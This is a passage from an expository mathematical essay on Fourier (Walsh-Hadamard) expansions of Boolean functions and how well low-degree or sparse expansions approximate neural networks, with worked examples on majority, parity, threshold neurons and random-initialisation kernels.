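# Approximating neural networks by low-degree and sparse Fourier functions on Boolean inputs

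## Functions on Boolean inputs and their Fourier expansions

A Boolean input is a variable with two possible values, such as true and false or 0 and 1. If we write the two values as −1 and +1, any real-valued function of $n$ Boolean inputs equals a weighted sum of parity functions, each of which is the product of some of the inputs. This sum is called the function's Fourier expansion, or Walsh-Hadamard expansion, and it is unique. A neural network with Boolean inputs computes a function of this kind, so it has a Fourier expansion.

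The full expansion has $2^n$ terms, so it is no easier to handle than a table of all the network's outputs. It is more useful for networks where most of these terms are close to zero, because a sum of a few hundred terms can then replace the network for some purposes. Such a sum is quick to evaluate, and each term involves a known set of inputs. *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024) uses these sums to calculate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. The method relies on the premise that networks tend to learn functions with short expansions. The central question about these approximations is whether that premise holds, and why it should.

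O'Donnell (2021) traces the Fourier expansion to Walsh, who in 1923 introduced a family of functions with only the values −1 and +1 and compared it with the sines and cosines of ordinary Fourier analysis. Muller seems to have been the first to use the coefficients to study Boolean functions, in the 1950s, and Golomb the first to notice the link to Walsh's work. The name "Walsh–Hadamard transform" also refers to the Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1s and −1s that converts the list of coefficients into the list of function values.

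### Parity functions and their coefficients

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ with every $x_i$ equal to −1 or +1, and let $S$ be any subset of the positions 1 to $n$. The parity function on $S$ is

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i .$$

It equals +1 when an even number of the inputs in $S$ are −1, and −1 when an odd number are. For the empty set it is the constant 1. The Fourier expansion of $f$ is

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S)\, \chi_S(x),$$

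and the number $\hat f(S)$ is the Fourier coefficient of $f$ on $S$.

Interpolation gives the expansion. For a fixed input $a$, the product of the factors $(1 + a_i x_i)/2$ over all $i$ equals 1 when $x = a$ and 0 at every other input. Multiplying this product by $f(a)$ and summing over all $2^n$ choices of $a$ gives $f$ exactly. Expanding the brackets leaves a weighted sum of products of distinct $x_i$, which are the parity functions. The expansion is unique because the functions on $n$ binary inputs form a space of dimension $2^n$, so the $2^n$ parity functions that span it must be linearly independent.

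Interpolation is a clumsy way to get a single coefficient. There is a direct formula,

$$\hat f(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x)\,\chi_S(x)\,],$$

where the average runs over all $2^n$ inputs with equal probability. If $f$ also has outputs −1 and +1, this is simply the share of inputs on which $f$ agrees with the parity minus the share on which it disagrees.

The formula works because the parity functions are orthogonal. In the product $\chi_S \chi_T$, every input that belongs to both sets appears squared and drops out, since $x_i^2 = 1$. This leaves the parity of the inputs that lie in exactly one of the two sets. Under uniform random inputs, the $x_i$ are independent and each averages to zero, so this parity also averages to zero unless $S = T$, when it is the constant 1. Averaging $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ therefore gives the coefficient of $\chi_S$ in the expansion.

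### Three-bit majority, worked in full

The output of the majority function on three inputs is whichever of −1 and +1 occurs more often among them. Its expansion is

$$\mathrm{Maj}(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3 .$$

Majority agrees with $x_1$ on six of the eight inputs, so the coefficient of $x_1$ is $(6-2)/8 = 1/2$, and by symmetry $x_2$ and $x_3$ have the same coefficient. It agrees with $x_1x_2x_3$ only on the two unanimous inputs, so that coefficient is $(2-6)/8 = -1/2$. It agrees with $x_1x_2$, or the product of any other pair, on exactly half the inputs, so those coefficients are 0. Half the sum of the inputs is 3/2 when all three are +1 and 1/2 when only two are, but majority equals 1 in both cases. The cubic term corrects the difference by subtracting 1/2 in the first case and adding 1/2 in the second.

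Computing every coefficient separately takes about $2^n$ additions for each of $2^n$ coefficients. The fast Walsh-Hadamard transform, which O'Donnell credits to Lechner, needs only $n \cdot 2^n$ additions and subtractions. It goes through the inputs one at a time. For each input it pairs up the entries of the table that differ only in that input and replaces every pair $(a, b)$ by $(a+b,\ a-b)$. After $n$ passes, a division by $2^n$ leaves the coefficients. For majority this takes 24 steps:

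| Input | Majority | After pass on x1 | After pass on x2 | After pass on x3 | Term | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | constant | 0 |
| − + + | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | x1 | 1/2 |
| + − + | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | x2 | 1/2 |
| − − + | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | x1x2 | 0 |
| + + − | 1 | 0 | −2 | 4 | x3 | 1/2 |
| − + − | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | x1x3 | 0 |
| + − − | −1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | x2x3 | 0 |
| − − − | −1 | 0 | 2 | −4 | x1x2x3 | −1/2 |

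For a function of 13 variables, the fast transform takes 106,496 steps, while the naive method takes about 67 million. But the fast transform still needs the value of $f$ at every possible input, and a function of 236 variables has more than $10^{71}$ possible inputs. For functions of that size, we can only query the network on a tiny sample of inputs and hope that few coefficients matter.

### Fourier weight and Parseval's identity

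The degree of a term is the number of inputs in it, and the degree of a function is the largest degree among its non-zero terms. Majority on three inputs has degree 3. That number alone is a poor description, since three of the four terms have degree 1, and a better one comes from the sizes of the coefficients. Squaring the expansion and averaging over uniform inputs removes all the cross terms, by orthogonality, and leaves Parseval's identity:

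$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2] = \sum_S \hat f(S)^2 .$$

The Fourier weight of a group of terms is the sum of their squared coefficients. The coefficient of the constant term is the mean of $f$, so the weight on all the other terms is the variance of $f$. If the outputs are −1 and +1, $f(x)^2$ is always 1 and the total weight is 1, so the weight of a group is its share of the total.

For majority the share at degree 1 is $3 \times 1/4 = 3/4$, and the share at degree 3 is $1/4$. (The lecture notes by O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, print 1/2 for both, which is a slip: the three linear coefficients alone contribute 1/4 each.)

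Like the majority, the parity of the same three inputs, $x_1x_2x_3$, is +1 on half of the eight input combinations and treats all three inputs alike. But it is already a parity function, so its expansion is a single term with coefficient 1, and all of its weight is at degree 3. As a result, someone who knows two of the three inputs can guess the parity correctly only 50% of the time, while knowing just one is enough to guess the majority correctly 75% of the time. More generally, Bun (2022) notes in *Basics of Boolean Fourier Analysis* that the parity of all $n$ inputs has one non-zero coefficient, at degree $n$.

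### The best approximation on a chosen set of terms

Suppose that one wants to approximate $f$ using only the terms in some collection $\mathcal F$, for example all terms of degree at most 2, or some particular list of 500 terms. Let $g$ be a candidate with coefficient $c_S$ on each $S$ in $\mathcal F$. Parseval's identity, applied to the difference $f - g$, gives the mean squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2] = \sum_{S \in \mathcal F} (\hat f(S) - c_S)^2 + \sum_{S \notin \mathcal F} \hat f(S)^2 .$$

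The second sum does not depend on the coefficients $c_S$, and the first vanishes when $c_S = \hat f(S)$. So the best approximation keeps the original coefficients and deletes the other terms, and its error is the weight of the deleted terms. Bun (2022) proves this in *Spectral Concentration and Learning* for the terms up to a given degree, and the same argument works for any collection of terms. It follows that the best $k$ terms to keep are those with the largest coefficients in absolute value.

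Without the cubic term, majority becomes $(x_1+x_2+x_3)/2$. This is off by 1/2 on every input, so the mean squared error is 1/4, the square of the dropped coefficient. Dividing by 3 instead of 2 would keep the approximation between −1 and +1, but would raise the error to 1/3. For parity on three inputs, the best approximation of degree at most 2 is the constant 0, and its error is 1, the whole variance.

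Papers on network approximation usually report R squared, the share of the output's variance that the approximation reproduces. On uniform inputs, and with the constant term kept, R squared is 1 minus the ratio of the deleted weight to the variance. It is 0.75 for the linear approximation to majority and 0 for the quadratic approximation to parity. An approximation with a low R squared can still have the right sign. For example, the sign of the linear approximation to majority, $(x_1+x_2+x_3)/2$, is correct on all eight inputs. O'Donnell shows that if $f$ has outputs −1 and +1, the share of inputs where $g$ has the wrong sign is at most the mean squared error, because $g$ is off by at least 1 on each of those inputs. The share can be much smaller.

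All of this depends on the inputs being uniformly distributed. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always take the same value in the data, then $x_1x_2$ is always 1 and is no longer orthogonal to the constant term. The best coefficient for one term then depends on which other terms we keep, and the error no longer equals the weight of the deleted terms. A short sum can therefore approximate a network well on uniformly random inputs but badly on the inputs the network receives in use.

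### Low degree is not the same as few terms

A function's Fourier expansion can be short in two senses, and papers sometimes switch between them. Low degree means that every non-zero term involves few inputs. Sparsity, usually written $k$, is the number of non-zero terms, whatever their degree.

Low degree does put a limit on the number of terms. A function of degree $d$ has at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$$

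of them, which for fixed $d$ grows like $n^d$. How much of a limit this is depends heavily on $n$. Two of the protein datasets that Gorji and colleagues use have 13 and 236 binary features. At degree 3 the bound is 378 terms for the smaller one, out of 8,192 possible. For the larger it is 2,190,907. That is a vanishing fraction of all $2^{236}$ terms, but nobody would call a sum of two million terms compact, and "low-degree, hence sparse" is only comforting when $n$ is small or when most of the permitted terms turn out to be empty anyway.

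The inference fails altogether in the other direction. The parity of all $n$ inputs has sparsity 1 and the highest degree possible.

Degree measures the order of interaction between inputs. A function has degree at most $d$ exactly when it is a sum of pieces that each depend on at most $d$ inputs. Each piece contributes at most $2^d$ terms, so for $p$ pieces Gorji and colleagues get a sparsity of order $p \cdot 2^d$, which does not depend on $n$. This bound is far better than the binomial one when $p$ is small. For example, a degree-3 function made of 50 pieces has at most 400 terms, even with 236 inputs.

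Functions with only two output values are even more constrained. If a function with outputs −1 and +1 has degree $d$, all its coefficients are whole multiples of $2^{1-d}$, as one of O'Donnell's exercises shows. Each non-zero coefficient then contributes at least $4^{1-d}$ to a total weight of 1, so there can be at most $4^{d-1}$ of them. For degree 3 that is 16 terms, however many inputs there are. This 16-term limit applies only to a classifier's final yes-or-no answer, and only when that answer has no weight above degree 3. Researchers usually study a network's real-valued output instead, which has a little weight spread over many terms of higher degree.

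Exact degree and exact sparsity are too sensitive to small changes in a function to be useful for describing networks. Bun gives the example of logical AND, with −1 standing for true, which equals −1 when all $n$ inputs are −1 and +1 on every other input. All $2^n$ of its coefficients are non-zero and its degree is $n$, so it is as complex as a function can be by either measure. Yet it is nearly constant, and with 13 inputs, less than 0.05% of the weight lies outside the constant term. Useful statements about networks are therefore approximate, and say that all but a share ε of the weight lies on terms of degree at most $d$, or on a particular set of $k$ terms.

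### Two ways in which a network becomes a function of binary inputs

In some applications the features are already binary, as in the 13-feature dataset for which Gorji and colleagues trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. Categorical features can be made binary by one-hot encoding, which replaces a feature with $m$ possible values by $m$ binary features, exactly one of which is on. Most uniformly random inputs are then combinations that no real example could have. Continuous features can be made binary by sorting their values into bins. The whole model is then a single function, with one Fourier expansion that covers every input the model can receive.

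Such features usually come as 0 and 1, and the usual conversion sends 0 to +1 and 1 to −1. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses this conversion in its expansion for 0/1 inputs, and its coefficients are the same averages as above. Gorji and colleagues put a factor $1/\sqrt{2^n}$ in front of the sum, so dividing their coefficients by $\sqrt{2^n}$, about 90 when $n$ is 13, converts them to averages. The opposite conversion, with 1 as +1, flips the sign of every odd-degree coefficient but does not change the weights. Using products of the raw 0s and 1s gives the AND expansion, which has different terms and sparsity.

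The other route is to fix one input, say a sentence of $n$ words, and vary which words the model receives. Each word is either kept (+1) or masked (−1), and the masking function of that sentence maps these choices to the model's output. The original features need not be binary, but each input has its own function, and one has to choose what replaces the masked parts. Gorji and colleagues use a definition from earlier work on SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features. In this definition, kept features take their values from the fixed input, masked features take theirs from a background dataset, and the model's output is averaged over that dataset.

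Majority shows how much hangs on these choices. Let $z_i$ be +1 if input $i$ is kept and −1 if it is masked, and let every masked input become −1. For the fixed input (+1, +1, +1), the masking function is majority again, in the variables $z_i$. For the fixed input (+1, +1, −1), the third input is −1 whether one keeps it or not, and the masking function is

$$-\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2 + \tfrac12 z_1 z_2 ,$$

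with a pairwise interaction that majority itself does not have. If masked inputs take uniformly random values instead, and one averages over them, the function for (+1, +1, +1) changes as well, to $\tfrac{11}{16} + \tfrac{3}{16}(z_1+z_2+z_3) - \tfrac{1}{16}(z_1z_2+z_1z_3+z_2z_3) - \tfrac{1}{16}z_1z_2z_3$. It has eight terms where majority has four.

When a model has binary features, filling in masked features from a fixed background, as above, produces masking functions of no higher degree than the model. This is because a term of degree 3 in the model, for example, can only produce terms in the same three variables $z_i$. However, a masking function can have many more terms than the model. The parity of all $n$ inputs is a single term, but if masked inputs are filled in at random, its average output is 0 unless every input is kept. The expansion of that masking function has all $2^n$ terms,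 each with a coefficient of size $2^{-n}$.

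## Which functions have good low-degree or sparse approximations

A function has a good low-degree approximation if flipping a few of its inputs rarely changes its output. Parity is the opposite extreme, because flipping any one input changes its output. Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity measure how easily the output changes, and a low value of either limits how much Fourier weight the function can have at high degree.

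### Average sensitivity

Let $f$ have outputs −1 and +1. An input $x_i$ is pivotal at a point $x$ if flipping it alone changes $f(x)$, and its influence is the fraction of all $2^n$ points at which it is pivotal. The average sensitivity $I[f]$ is the sum of the $n$ influences, which equals the expected number of pivotal inputs at a random point.

To write an influence in terms of Fourier coefficients, take half the difference between $f$ with $x_i = +1$ and $f$ with $x_i = -1$. This is ±1 where $x_i$ is pivotal and 0 elsewhere, so its mean square is the influence. In the expansion, the terms without $x_i$ cancel, and the others lose the factor $x_i$ but keep their coefficients. By Parseval's identity, the influence of $x_i$ is therefore the total weight of the terms that contain $x_i$. Summing over $i$ counts each set $S$ once for every input in it:

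$$I[f] = \sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2 .$$

In three-input majority, an input is pivotal when the other two differ, which happens half the time, so the average sensitivity is $3 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac32$. The weights from the previous section give the same value, $\tfrac34 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times 3 = \tfrac32$. The formula also holds for real-valued functions if we define an input's influence as the mean square of half the change in the function's value when that input is flipped.

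In this sum, terms of degree $d$ or more count at least $d$ times, so

$$\sum_{|S| \ge d} \hat f(S)^2 \le \frac{I[f]}{d} .$$

The average sensitivity of a function with outputs −1 and +1 ranges from 0 for a constant to $n$ for the parity of all $n$ inputs. For the AND of 13 inputs it is about 0.003, so the bound implies that almost all the weight is on the constant term.

### Noise sensitivity

The noise sensitivity of $f$, written $\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f]$, is the probability that the output changes when each bit of a random input $x$ flips independently with probability $\delta$. The noise stability of $f$ is the average of $f(x)f(y)$, where $y$ is the noisy copy of $x$. If $f$ outputs only −1 and +1, its noise stability equals $1 - 2\,\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f]$.

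Each product $x_i y_i$ averages $1-2\delta$, so $\chi_S(x)\chi_S(y)$ averages $(1-2\delta)^{|S|}$, while the product of two different parities averages zero. The noise stability is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by $(1-2\delta)^{|S|}$. Since the squared coefficients add up to 1,

$$\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f] = \frac12 \sum_S \left(1 - (1-2\delta)^{|S|}\right) \hat f(S)^2 .$$

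At $\delta = 0.05$, the factor $(1-2\delta)^{|S|}$ is 0.9 for a term of degree 1 and about 0.12 for a term of degree 20. A function whose output rarely changes under the noise therefore cannot have much weight on high-degree terms.

For terms of degree $1/\delta$ or more, the factor is at most $e^{-2}$, about 0.135. Such terms add at least 0.43 times their weight to the noise sensitivity, and this gives the lemma

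$$\sum_{|S| \ge 1/\delta} \hat f(S)^2 \le \frac{2}{1-e^{-2}}\,\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f] \le 3\,\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f] .$$

O'Donnell notes that the noise sensitivity is at most $\delta\, I[f]$. So the lemma's bound is at worst about three times weaker than the bound from average sensitivity, and for some functions it is far stronger.

### One threshold neuron

A threshold neuron outputs +1 if a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and −1 otherwise. Raising $x_i$ can change the output in only one direction, set by the sign of $w_i$. The half-difference for $x_i$ therefore never changes sign, so its mean, which is the coefficient of $x_i$, equals the influence up to sign. The squares of these $n$ coefficients sum to at most 1, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the influences sum to at most $\sqrt n$. Majority comes close to this limit, with an average sensitivity of about $0.8\sqrt n$.

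This bound is weak. With 100 inputs, majority has an average sensitivity of about 8, so we would have to keep all terms up to degree 80 to be sure of capturing 90% of the weight. With 10,000 inputs, we would have to go up to degree 800.

Majority's average sensitivity is large mostly because it counts every single-bit flip that changes the output. Such flips exist only at near-ties, which make up a share of order $1/\sqrt n$ of all points, but at each near-tie, flipping any one of about half the bits changes the output. Average sensitivity therefore counts each near-tie about $n/2$ times, while noise sensitivity counts it at most once.

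Peres showed in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority* that noise of rate $\delta$ changes a threshold neuron's output with probability at most $2\sqrt\delta$, whatever the weights, threshold and number of inputs. By the lemma, the weight at degree $1/\delta$ or more is then at most $6\sqrt\delta$. Setting $6\sqrt\delta = \varepsilon$ shows that terms of degree up to $36/\varepsilon^2$ approximate the neuron with squared error at most $\varepsilon$, for every $n$. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm (2001) proved in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* a bound of order $\delta^{1/4}$, which would give a larger degree, of order $1/\varepsilon^4$.

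The main idea of Peres's proof is to sort the inputs at random into $m$ groups and count how many groups agree with the output. A group agrees if its part of the weighted sum has the same sign as the output. Suppose that the threshold is 0 and $\delta = 1/m$. Flipping all the inputs in one group is then the same as applying noise of rate $\delta$. This changes the output only if the group's part of the sum outweighs the rest, in which case the group agrees with the original output. Otherwise the rest determines the output, and the group agrees with it half the time. So if $p$ is the probability of a change, an average of $m(1+p)/2$ groups agree with the original output. But the number that agree is at most the number with the more common sign. Since the signs of the $m$ groups are independent fair coin tosses, that number exceeds $m/2$ by at most $\sqrt m/2$ on average. Hence $mp/2 \le \sqrt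 m/2$, and $p \le 1/\sqrt m = \sqrt\delta$. Ties and other values of $\delta$ raise the constant to 2, and a non-zero threshold acts like the weight of one more input.

The order $1/\varepsilon^2$ is right for majority, but the constant 36 is far too large. As $n$ grows, the noise stability of majority approaches $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(1-2\delta)$. Expanding this in powers of $1-2\delta$ gives the weight at each degree, which is about 0.637 at degree 1, 0.106 at degree 3, 0.048 at degree 5, and zero at even degrees. Terms up to degree 25 carry 90% of the weight, whereas the general bound guarantees this only at degree 3,600. The weight above degree $d$ is about $0.5/\sqrt d$, so halving the error takes four times the degree.

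The argument also applies to networks with more than one neuron. If the first hidden layer consists of $s$ threshold neurons, the network's output can change only when at least one of them changes, so its noise sensitivity is at most $2s\sqrt\delta$. All but $\varepsilon$ of the weight then lies below degree $36s^2/\varepsilon^2$, no matter what the later layers compute. This degree bound quickly becomes too large to be useful. With ten neurons and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is already 360,000. The noise sensitivity bound still shows that narrow networks of this kind can't compute parity. At $\delta = 1/n$, the parity of $n$ inputs has a noise sensitivity of at least 0.43, so computing it takes at least $0.2\sqrt n$ threshold neurons in the first layer.

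The same argument works for a neuron that takes the sign of a polynomial instead of a weighted sum. *On Boolean PCSPs with Polynomial Threshold Polymorphisms* (2025) uses a bound on noise sensitivity to show that these functions also have most of their Fourier weight at low degree if the polynomial's degree is bounded.

### Majority is low-degree but not sparse

Majority is easy to describe in other ways, but approximating it with parities takes many terms. About $2/\pi$, or 64%, of its weight lies at degree 1, split equally among the $n$ linear terms. No other term has a larger coefficient, because the largest coefficient of a monotone function with mean zero always belongs to a single input. With 101 inputs, reproducing half the variance therefore takes about 80 terms, and reaching 64% takes all 101 linear terms. The next 10% or so lies at degree 3, split equally among 166,650 terms.

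Functions that are slightly more stable than majority have sparse approximations. *On Robust Concepts and Small Neural Nets* (Deshpande and Karmalkar, 2017) builds on Bourgain's theorem that a function whose noise sensitivity is well below $\sqrt\delta$ is close to a function of only $k$ inputs, where $k$ does not depend on $n$. A function of $k$ inputs has at most $2^k$ Fourier terms. Majority narrowly fails this condition on noise sensitivity, since its own is about $0.64\sqrt\delta$.

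Deshpande and Karmalkar use the theorem to argue in the opposite direction, from stability to small networks. A two-layer threshold network can compute any function of $k$ inputs with at most $2^k$ hidden neurons, one for each combination of the $k$ inputs where the function equals +1. So every sufficiently stable function is close to a network whose size does not depend on $n$. In general, $k$ can be exponential in $1/\delta$, but they get a polynomial bound for functions that a single threshold neuron computes.

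### The sum of the absolute coefficients

A more general condition for sparsity uses the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients,

$$L = \sum_S |\hat f(S)| .$$

Keep the terms whose coefficients are at least $\varepsilon/L$ in absolute value and delete the rest. There can be at most $L^2/\varepsilon$ such terms, because otherwise their absolute values would sum to more than $L$. The squared error is the weight of the deleted terms, and since each deleted coefficient is smaller than $\varepsilon/L$,

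$$\sum_{\text{deleted}} \hat f(S)^2 \le \frac{\varepsilon}{L} \sum_{\text{deleted}} |\hat f(S)| \le \varepsilon .$$

The bound does not depend on degree. The parity of all $n$ inputs has degree $n$ but $L = 1$. The AND of $n$ inputs has $2^n$ non-zero coefficients, but nearly all are so small that $L$ is below 3, so $9/\varepsilon$ terms are enough for every $n$. For majority, the linear terms alone contribute about $0.8\sqrt n$ to $L$, so the bound grows with $n$, as any correct bound must. For a function with outputs −1 and +1, $L$ can be as large as $2^{n/2}$, which makes the bound trivial.

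### Decision trees and constant-depth circuits

Decision trees satisfy both conditions. A decision tree tests one input at each node, branches on its value, and outputs the number written at the leaf it reaches. Its depth $d$ is the largest number of tests on any path. For each leaf, the function that is 1 on inputs reaching that leaf and 0 elsewhere is a product of at most $d$ factors of the form $(1 \pm x_i)/2$. Multiplying out this product gives at most $2^d$ terms, whose absolute coefficients sum to 1. A tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d$ leaves, so its expansion has degree at most $d$ and at most $4^d$ terms.

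For unbalanced trees, the number of leaves $s$ gives better bounds. If the outputs lie between −1 and +1, then $L$ is at most $s$, and $s^2/\varepsilon$ terms suffice. For a tree of depth 10, the $4^d$ bound allows over a million terms, but if the tree has only 50 leaves, 25,000 terms are enough for a squared error of 0.1. Any tree with 50 leaves and outputs −1 and +1, whatever its depth, also has at least 90% of its weight at degree 9 or lower, because few random inputs get past depth 9.

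Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved the best-known result of this type for logic circuits. Their theorem covers circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may take any number of inputs but the number of layers is fixed. In a version that Tal tightened and Bun states, a circuit with $s$ gates and depth $k$ has all but $\varepsilon$ of its weight up to a degree of order

$$(\log s)^{k-1} \log(1/\varepsilon) .$$

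If a constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates has polynomially many gates in $n$, nearly all its Fourier weight lies at degrees up to some power of $\log n$. Parity has all its weight at degree $n$, so no such circuit can compute it.

This theorem does not apply to neural networks with a fixed number of layers, because a threshold neuron can do more than an AND or OR gate. A single neuron can compute majority, whose Fourier weight beyond degree $d$ falls only like $1/\sqrt d$. For a small circuit of AND and OR gates with fixed depth, that weight falls exponentially with $d$, so no such circuit of polynomial size can compute majority.

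All these classes are unusual among Boolean functions. O'Donnell shows that if the output at every point is an independent coin toss, then with probability at least 1/2, more than a quarter of the Fourier weight lies above degree $n/2$. Any networks that have short expansions have them because the functions they compute are atypical.

### Replacing the activations by polynomials

Networks used in practice have several layers and smooth or piecewise linear activations. A direct way to bound the degree needed to approximate them is to replace each activation with a polynomial and multiply everything out. On Boolean inputs $x_i^2 = 1$, so the resulting polynomial reduces to a Fourier expansion of the same or lower degree.

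Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, start with networks whose neurons square their weighted sums. Each layer doubles the degree, so $t$ layers compute a polynomial of degree at most $2^t$. They then use these networks to approximate networks with sigmoid activations, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, provided the absolute values of each neuron's weights and bias sum to at most $B$ (they write $L$ for this bound). This keeps every weighted sum between $-B$ and $B$, which is necessary because a polynomial can approximate a sigmoid well only on a bounded interval.

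Up to logarithmic factors, each sigmoid needs a polynomial of degree about $B(t + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ to keep the error of the whole network below $\varepsilon$. This degree depends on the number of layers $t$ because a neuron can multiply the errors in its inputs by up to $B$ times the slope of its activation. The early layers therefore have to be more accurate than the final output. If each sigmoid is replaced by a polynomial of degree $r$, a network of $t$ layers becomes a polynomial of degree up to $r^t$.

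The ReLU activation, $\max(0, z)$, is harder to approximate because of its corner at zero. By Jackson's theorem, a polynomial of degree $r$ can approximate it between $-B$ and $B$ with an error of order $B/r$. *Jackson's Inequality on the Hypercube* (Ivanisvili, Vershynin and Xie, 2024) also uses this classical result. ReLU outputs can also grow by a factor of $B$ from layer to layer. Accounting for the approximation error and this growth through $t$ layers gives a degree of order $tB^t/\varepsilon$ for each activation. For three layers with $B = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring the constant, the degree is 240 per activation and $240^3$, or about 14 million, for the network.

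A function of $n$ Boolean inputs has degree at most $n$, so bounds of this size are vacuous for most real networks. Gorji and colleagues' network for 13 features has three hidden layers, so even cubic polynomials would only give a degree bound of 27. A realistic $B$ is not small either, since a neuron with 300 incoming weights of average magnitude 0.05 has $B = 15$.

In return, the method gives a guarantee that holds for every input, and therefore for any distribution of inputs. Bounds on sensitivity cannot provide this for real-valued functions. Ivanisvili and colleagues construct functions with values between −1 and +1 whose sensitivity is bounded in the following sense. At any input, the changes in output from flipping each of the $n$ bits separately add up to at most a constant independent of $n$. Even so, any polynomial that stays within 1/3 of such a function at every input must have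 a degree proportional to $n$. On average over uniform inputs, however, a constant approximates these functions well. Each flip changes the output by an amount of order $1/n$, so the average sensitivity, and therefore the variance, is also of order $1/n$.

The restriction on the weights is also hard to avoid. Livni and colleagues show that, under an assumption from complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn all two-layer sigmoid or ReLU networks if $B$ can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. If all these networks had accurate approximations of some fixed degree, regression on the low-degree terms would learn them efficiently.

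### Small networks that compute parity

With large enough weights, a small ReLU network can compute parity exactly. Let $m = (n - \sum_i x_i)/2$ be the number of inputs equal to −1, and write $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ for $\max(0,z)$. Livni and colleagues point out that $\mathrm{relu}(z) - \mathrm{relu}(z-1)$ is 0 for every whole number $z \le 0$ and 1 for every whole number $z \ge 1$, so two ReLUs can replace a threshold neuron. Adding up thresholds at $m = 1, 2, \dots, n$ with alternating signs gives parity, and merging the repeated ReLUs leaves a single hidden layer of $n$ neurons:

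$$\chi_{\{1,\dots,n\}}(x) = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(m) + 4\,\mathrm{relu}(m-1) - 4\,\mathrm{relu}(m-2) + \dots \pm 4\,\mathrm{relu}(m-n+1) .$$

For three inputs, the right-hand side is 1, −1, 1 and −1 as $m$ goes from 0 to 3.

Deeper networks need even fewer neurons to compute parity. Two ReLUs compute an absolute value, since $|z| = \mathrm{relu}(z) + \mathrm{relu}(-z)$. With 236 inputs, $|m - 128|$ is at most 128, and it is even exactly when $m$ is. Subtracting 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 in turn, and taking the absolute value each time, leaves 0, 1 or 2. Doing the same with 1 gives 1 if $m$ is even and 0 if it is odd. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives the parity of all 236 inputs, so eight layers of two ReLUs each are enough. The lower limit of $0.2\sqrt n$ neurons does not apply, because a ReLU, unlike a threshold neuron, can output the count itself.

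Parity has only one Fourier term, so it is sparse but has no good low-degree approximation. Taking the AND of each of $n/2$ disjoint pairs of inputs, and then the parity of the results, gives a function with no good approximation of either kind. The AND of two inputs is $\tfrac12(1 + x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)$, so the product of all the ANDs has $2^n$ coefficients, each of size $2^{-n/2}$. Any half of the terms therefore carries exactly half of the Fourier weight. A network can compute this function with two layers of $n/2$ ReLUs, one for the ANDs and one for the parity.

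The networks that Gorji and colleagues trained have 300 neurons in each hidden layer, enough to compute either function of their 13 features. So neither the size nor the depth of a network guarantees a short expansion. If networks do have short expansions, it must be because of the weights they typically have, at random initialisation or after training.

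## The spectrum of randomly initialised networks

Before training, a network's weights are random, so the function it computes is random too. If its layers are infinitely wide, we can calculate the function's average Fourier weight at each degree exactly. Gorji and colleagues begin their case for short expansions by citing a theorem that high-degree coefficients tend to be smaller than low-degree ones, from which they infer that randomly initialised networks are low-degree functions. The theorem is correct, but it isn't enough to support this inference, because there are far more high-degree terms than low-degree ones. Whether the high-degree terms have a small total Fourier weight depends on the activation function, the depth and the size of the network's weights.

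### The conjugate kernel

Take a fully connected network with $n$ inputs, each −1 or +1. Draw every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_w^2/m$, where $m$ is the number of neurons in the layer below, and every bias from a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_b^2$. The output is a sum of $m$ random contributions, one from each neuron in the last hidden layer. As the layers grow wider, the central limit theorem makes the outputs at any set of inputs jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. Its mean here is zero, so its distribution depends only on the covariance

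$$K(x,y) = \mathbb{E}[f(x)f(y)],$$

where the average runs over the random weights. This covariance is the network's conjugate kernel.

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, compute the kernel layer by layer. In the first layer, the weighted sums for inputs $x$ and $y$ have covariance $\sigma_w^2 \langle x,y\rangle/n + \sigma_b^2$. For each later layer, take two Gaussian variables $u$ and $v$ with the covariances from the layer below, average $\varphi(u)\varphi(v)$, where $\varphi$ is the activation, multiply by $\sigma_w^2$ and add $\sigma_b^2$. Every input on the cube has the same length, so the only thing that differs between pairs of inputs is the inner product. The kernel therefore has the form

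$$K(x,y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\langle x,y\rangle}{n}\right)$$

for some function $\Phi$ of one variable. Its argument is the share of positions where $x$ and $y$ agree minus the share where they disagree.

### Why the coefficients are independent

Every kernel of this form has the parity functions as eigenvectors. To see this, let $z_i = x_i y_i$, so that $\langle x,y\rangle = z_1 + \dots + z_n$ and $\chi_S(y) = \chi_S(x)\chi_S(z)$. For fixed $x$, if $y$ is uniformly random, so is $z$. Hence

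$$\mathbb{E}_y[K(x,y)\chi_S(y)] = \chi_S(x)\; \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\chi_S(z)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_1+\dots+z_n}{n}\right)\right].$$

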